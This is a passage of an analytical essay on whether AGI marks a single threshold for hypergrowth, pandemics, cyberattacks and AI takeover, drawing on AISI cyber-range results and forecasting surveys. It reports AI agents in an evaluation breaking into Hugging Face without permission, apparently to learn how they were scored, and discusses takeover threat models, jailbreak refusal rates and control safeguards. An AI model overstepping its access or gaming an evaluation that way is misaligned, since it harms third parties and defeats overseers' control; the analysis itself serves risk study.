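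The work left to humans is more likely to be in jobs where customers prefer a person. Newman's older essay suggests that nurses, chefs, therapists, musicians and athletes might keep their jobs. The earlier growth calculation assumes that people can't easily do without the other 5%. Cunningham gives a reason to doubt this. People once bought from local tailors, musicians and furniture-makers, but now they mostly buy factory furniture and listen to recordings. If AI offers good enough substitutes for the remaining human services, people may buy less from humans.

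Even if AI could not yet do some decisive task, the delay might be short. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) assumes that AGI will arrive by 2100 and estimates the time between AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. It gives about a 50% chance that this will take under three years and an 80% chance that it will take under ten. But the estimate excludes physical work, where a long tail of hard tasks seems more likely.

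### What would follow from automating science

People who agree about when AI will match human scientists can still disagree widely about what happens next. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra proposes a way to measure this disagreement. She takes the average pace of progress over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress at that pace those fields would make in each calendar year if AI became able to do all the intellectual work of their scientists in 2028.

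On what Cotra calls the classic "fast takeoff" view, AI takes months to improve its own software until it is vastly superhuman, while physical technology changes little. The AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow takeoff" view, AI can't improve itself so dramatically until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. The change is more gradual and visible, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science would speed research up modestly, or just prevent it from slowing down.

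We can compare her measure with hypergrowth. If technical progress normally raises output per person by 1.5% a year, doubling output annually through better technology alone would take about 47 years of progress every year. Progress under the fast view would easily exceed this, while progress under the sceptical view would fall far short. But building more robots of an existing design could also produce hypergrowth, so someone who doubts that AI will transform science might still have to accept that AGI makes hypergrowth possible.

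Newman's AGI should also lead to faster change than the AI in Cotra's example, which automates only intellectual work. AI that can do 95% of all work can already do most of the physical jobs that, on the slow view, hold back change. Cotra also says that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something weaker by it, and so they seem to expect a longer wait before superintelligence.

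Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed case for the sceptical view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". Berkman Klein Center's *AI normal technology* (2025) summarises their position as treating AI like electricity, whereas utopian and dystopian accounts both picture it as something like a separate species. In AI Snake Oil, they argue that the slowest sector will limit long-term growth, and that a shortage of new findings isn't holding science back. They write that if inventing steam power had been enough for an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one.

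Most of this concerns deployment, not capability. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that however capable AI becomes, it can't replace medical researchers if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Legal restrictions like this could hold back hypergrowth for decades, but they would do much less to stop a terrorist group, or AI that had already escaped human control.

They also object, more fundamentally, that the ability to do most jobs depends on how people have arranged the world around an AI system. It isn't really a property of the system itself, and nobody can confirm it in a laboratory. If so, people could identify Newman's AGI only after AI had spread through most of the economy. The sufficiency claim might then be true but useless as a forecast, because much of the change it predicts would already have happened.

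A critic on LessWrong replies in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, since they may be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it. On takeover, they argue that people can choose never to give AI unsupervised power, however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have good reasons to withhold it. This is a claim about what people will do, so Newman could accept it and still maintain that AGI would make a takeover possible.

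## Has progress since 2025 looked like one threshold or several, and what should forecasters do?

Newman's list of outcomes also includes a devastating cyberattack. The evidence about cyberattacks is the most direct, because researchers can build a computer network, tell an AI to break into it and count how often it succeeds. Nobody can safely test whether AI could start a deadly pandemic or take over a country. If AI could cause a devastating cyberattack while it still failed at much ordinary work, that outcome would have become possible before AGI.

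### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

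Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at the first range. Two versions that each had a 45% chance of succeeding on any attempt would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on the second range is more convincing evidence of improvement.

The average number of steps completed rose less abruptly than the number of finished attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, never finished the first range but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, while Mythos Preview completed 22. A long chain of steps can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps with one try at each. If its chance of success at each step is 90%, it finishes 3% of the time. At 96.3% it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60% of the time. Real attempts are more forgiving, since a model can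 often try a step again.

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, in hours of expert human work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could measure them only roughly because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take 8 hours or more.

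AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) gives results for the hardest so far, which has much better security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months developing the test, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to last much longer (Anews, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours*, 2026).

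Going from no successes to only successes within a few models looks very much like crossing a threshold. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The goal was also narrow, since the models had only to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password.

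Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a fairly good test of the second ability, and AISI's researchers thought the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra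 models. The definition doesn't require a model to be good at any other job.

### Attacks on real organisations

AI well short of Newman's AGI has already harmed a company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

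This was a serious loss of control but not an AI takeover, because the agents gained no lasting power over anyone. It gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AIs would cooperate, since hundreds of agents did so without permission. But they all came from one company and were working on the same evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs that belong to rivals would cooperate.

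In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his statement was not a finished forensic finding. The attack disrupted some online services, but regular payments continued.

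The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks exploited known weaknesses. AI tools made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but did not let attackers do anything an ordinary attacker couldn't. So far, the harm outside laboratories seems to come mostly from uplift.

Sceptics make a related point about Mythos Preview. As Epoch AI notes, GPT-5.5 roughly matched it on a range of cyber tests, and GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. That is a good reason not to assume a strong test result means disaster is imminent. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because companies restrict how the public can use them, and most people who could cause a catastrophe don't want to.

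Nobody has yet shown that AI can carry out a devastating cyberattack, so this outcome is not yet a counterexample to Newman. Breaking into one company falls far short of disabling a country's hospitals and power supply for weeks. But cost no longer looks like much of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so attacking 10,000 similar networks would cost about $1.7 million. Real defenders would make each attack more expensive and stop many of them, but a government or a large criminal group could afford far more than this.

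### What AI still does badly

For at least part of this period, AI was much weaker at everyday computer work than at hacking. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, the full-completion score was 20.6% in June 2026, a month after AISI reported that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network more often than not. That score predates GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do much better.

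The two percentages are not directly comparable, since each depends on how hard the test's designers made the tasks. A full-completion score also gives no credit to a model that does most of a task and then makes one mistake. Opus 4.6 similarly got halfway through the cyber range but never finished. Even so, the contrast would be strange in a person, since anyone who could take over a company's network could presumably also do routine office tasks on a computer.

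Some abilities seem to improve together. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's results for software tasks. This fits the idea that different kinds of work draw on the same few abilities. But software and hacking are closely related, so we can't infer from their similar rates of progress whether AI will improve as quickly at plumbing or hotel management.

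### Why cyberattacks don't settle the four main cases

Someone who thought that hypergrowth, space colonies, ultra-deadly pandemics and AI takeover all needed AGI could easily have predicted that AI would become good at hacking first, because hacking is unusually easy for AI to practise. So the cyber results are nearly as likely if Newman is right about those four outcomes as if he is wrong.

They are least informative about hypergrowth and space colonisation, which both probably depend on robots that can mine, build and repair. A model can recover a password without being able to do any of that.

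The cyber results show that AI can develop a dangerous skill while most people still have jobs. That removes one general reason to believe the necessity claim for pandemics, but biology is harder to practise than hacking. A laboratory experiment can take weeks and fail for reasons that never appear in any text. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models that were good at virology questions barely helped novices. A hacking test is much closer to real hacking than a biology quiz is to real laboratory work, so success in one field is a poor guide to success in the other.

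The cyber evidence matters most for takeover. Hacking could give AI money, computing power and somewhere to run without permission, which are the first things Karnofsky's AIs would need. But none of the tests involved governing people, surviving a long campaign to shut the AI down or keeping power stations running, and the July agents didn't have to evade a determined opponent for long. These results make an early takeover somewhat more plausible, because AI has acquired one of the necessary skills early, but they don't show how soon it will acquire the others.

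### Tracking each danger separately

Governments and companies can watch for each dangerous ability and respond when it appears, instead of forecasting AGI and preparing for everything at once. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) divide the threats to national security into rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control, which call for different responses. They suggest that states could deter each other from reckless bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like one. Such threats would do little to stop terrorists, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to track AI chips, companies to protect their models from theft, and models to refuse dangerous requests.

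The case for keeping AI virologists and hackers away from terrorists doesn't depend on whether the same AI can run a hotel. In that respect the strategy is a clear alternative to Newman's. But Hendrycks and colleagues call the threats intertwined, and argue that AI poses problems too broad for piecemeal measures. For example, a state that loses control of its AI would endanger its rivals too.

AI companies already use separate thresholds for different abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels for particular abilities, and a model that reaches one needs safeguards against that ability. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons work in a similar way. As a safeguard, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other 8.5% got through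 at random, a user who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. This is probably one reason OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

This system is practical because a company can strengthen its defences against hackers without first deciding whether it has built AGI. Its main weakness is that it can miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities, most obviously takeover. An AI might fall a little short of the thresholds for hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, yet be able to do something with all three that nobody had listed. Companies also write their own thresholds and can revise them, as Anthropic did in 2026.

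Forethought has asked which large change will come first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible paths:

- AI changes little until AI research suddenly speeds itself up, so AGI arrives in a world much like today's.
- AI transforms one industry after another, and governments gain experience with capable AI agents before AGI arrives.
- AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and cooperate, which could make them much better or much worse at dealing with whatever comes next.

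Forethought argues that anyone who thinks only about AGI is in effect assuming the first path. It considers the case for this assumption weak because technology rarely advances in large jumps and current AI already seems close to what some of the other changes would require. Events in 2026 seem to support this view. Before any intelligence explosion, AI agents attacked a real company, a model reached OpenAI's highest cyber level, and a prime minister called for new safeguards.

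Forethought suggests working out the order by comparing what each change requires technically, how much people are investing in it and how long it would take to spread. It also asks whether having one technology makes another more likely. Newman's view is an extreme case of such a link, since he thinks AI that could bring about any of the four outcomes could do almost everything else.

The order might also depend on people's choices. If governments and investors wanted better tools for cooperation before superintelligence, they could fund those tools and slow work on superintelligence. Forecasts could therefore change the order by influencing these choices. Forethought is more confident that the question matters than about any particular answer.

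### What a shared threshold does to a forecast

If a forecaster gives each of the four outcomes a 30% chance of being possible by a certain year, the chance that at least one of them will be possible still depends on how closely they are linked.

If each of the four has a 30% chance of becoming possible and they all share one threshold, there is a 30% chance of all four and a 70% chance of none. If they are independent, the chance of none is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance of at least one is 76%. The chance of all four is only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

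The truth is probably between one shared threshold and several separate ones, because all four outcomes depend on progress in chips and algorithms but also need different skills. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast. Each outcome has a 90% chance of being possible by a given year if progress is fast, and a 15% chance if it is slow. The overall chance for each outcome is then 30%.

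| How the outcomes are linked | At least one is possible | All four are possible | Chance of takeover if hypergrowth is possible | Chance of takeover if hypergrowth is not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Partly linked | 58% | 13% | 60% | 17% |
| Independent | 76% | 0.8% | 30% | 30% |

("Takeover" and "hypergrowth" here mean that AI is capable enough for them, whether or not they happen.)

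The last column matters most to anyone who finds Newman's necessity claim reassuring. If all four outcomes share a threshold, evidence that AI can't yet support hypergrowth also rules out a takeover. If the outcomes are only partly linked, the same evidence lowers the chance of takeover from 30% to 17%, which is still far too high to ignore.

Outcomes can also be closely linked without having the same threshold. Suppose AI always becomes capable of causing an ultra-deadly pandemic first, of the four outcomes, and hypergrowth last. The chances by a certain year might be 50% for the pandemic and 30% for hypergrowth. The chance of at least one outcome is then 50%, and the chance of all four is 30%. A forecaster who published only the 30% would forecast hypergrowth accurately but badly understate the danger of a pandemic.

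### How definitions move the date

Forecasters also have to decide which milestone they are forecasting. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two. The median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labour, when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

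The survey's date for full automation of occupations is 69 years later than its date for machines that can do every task. On the face of it, it shouldn't be later at all, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the date is later because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but the survey told people answering either question to consider feasibility, not adoption.

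Perhaps people imagined "tasks" as separate pieces of work and "occupations" as the harder job of fitting them together, which is close to Newman's condition that AI must adapt itself to a job. But Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the date by 10 to 15 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median also moved 13 years earlier for machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation. The 69-year gap is therefore poor evidence that the milestones are that far apart.

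It is still a reason for caution when borrowing a date for AGI. Either question could seem a reasonable match for Newman's definition, but choosing one over the other would move the forecast for all four outcomes by 69 years without any change in AI itself.

Smaller differences in wording matter too. Toner quotes a Google DeepMind definition of AGI that requires human-level ability at "most cognitive tasks", and one from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that requires "all" human cognitive capabilities. If a few tasks are far harder than the rest, AI could meet the first definition decades before the second. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stronger version whose criteria include a robotics test.

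### When one AGI date is enough

A single date for AGI, as Newman defines it, is a reasonable summary for outcomes that need nearly every kind of work. A finance ministry could use one to estimate when to expect hypergrowth, and a company could use one to plan a self-sufficient base on the Moon. The dates for these outcomes would not match exactly, but the differences would probably be small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks AGI could arrive at any time between 2030 and 2055 gains little from learning that hypergrowth might start a year earlier.

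The same one-year error can matter a great deal to someone preparing for a pandemic, especially if developing vaccines or installing better ventilation takes several years. Pandemics and takeover need their own forecasts because people could do some of the work that AI can't, and fairly few people might be enough. Cyberattacks also need their own forecast because AI's hacking skill has clearly advanced faster than its general usefulness.

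A forecast about one of these dangers should specify who is acting, how much people help the AI, which safeguards are on and how good the defences are. The interpretation of the Zero Energy result depends on all four. Forecasters might usefully ask whether, by the end of 2028, a model will break into a similar network in at least five out of ten attempts while a trained security team tries to stop it. AISI is already planning a version that tests models from outside the network as well as from inside.

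The NCSC has made a similar forecast, that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. People will be able to check this without agreeing on whether AGI exists.

Forecasters who do give an AGI date could add one conditional probability for each danger, such as the chance that AI could take over by 2035 if robots still can't do most physical jobs. Someone who accepts Newman's necessity claim should put this close to zero. Someone who agrees with Cotra that AI could rule while people still did the physical work should put it much higher. The conditional forecast would reveal this disagreement even if both gave the same date for AGI.

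Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. They suggest two triggers for revising forecasts that assume slow progress: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a good reason to move forecasts for office work and hacking to earlier dates, and probably those for takeover too. Forecasts of hypergrowth and space colonisation should move less unless robots are also improving.
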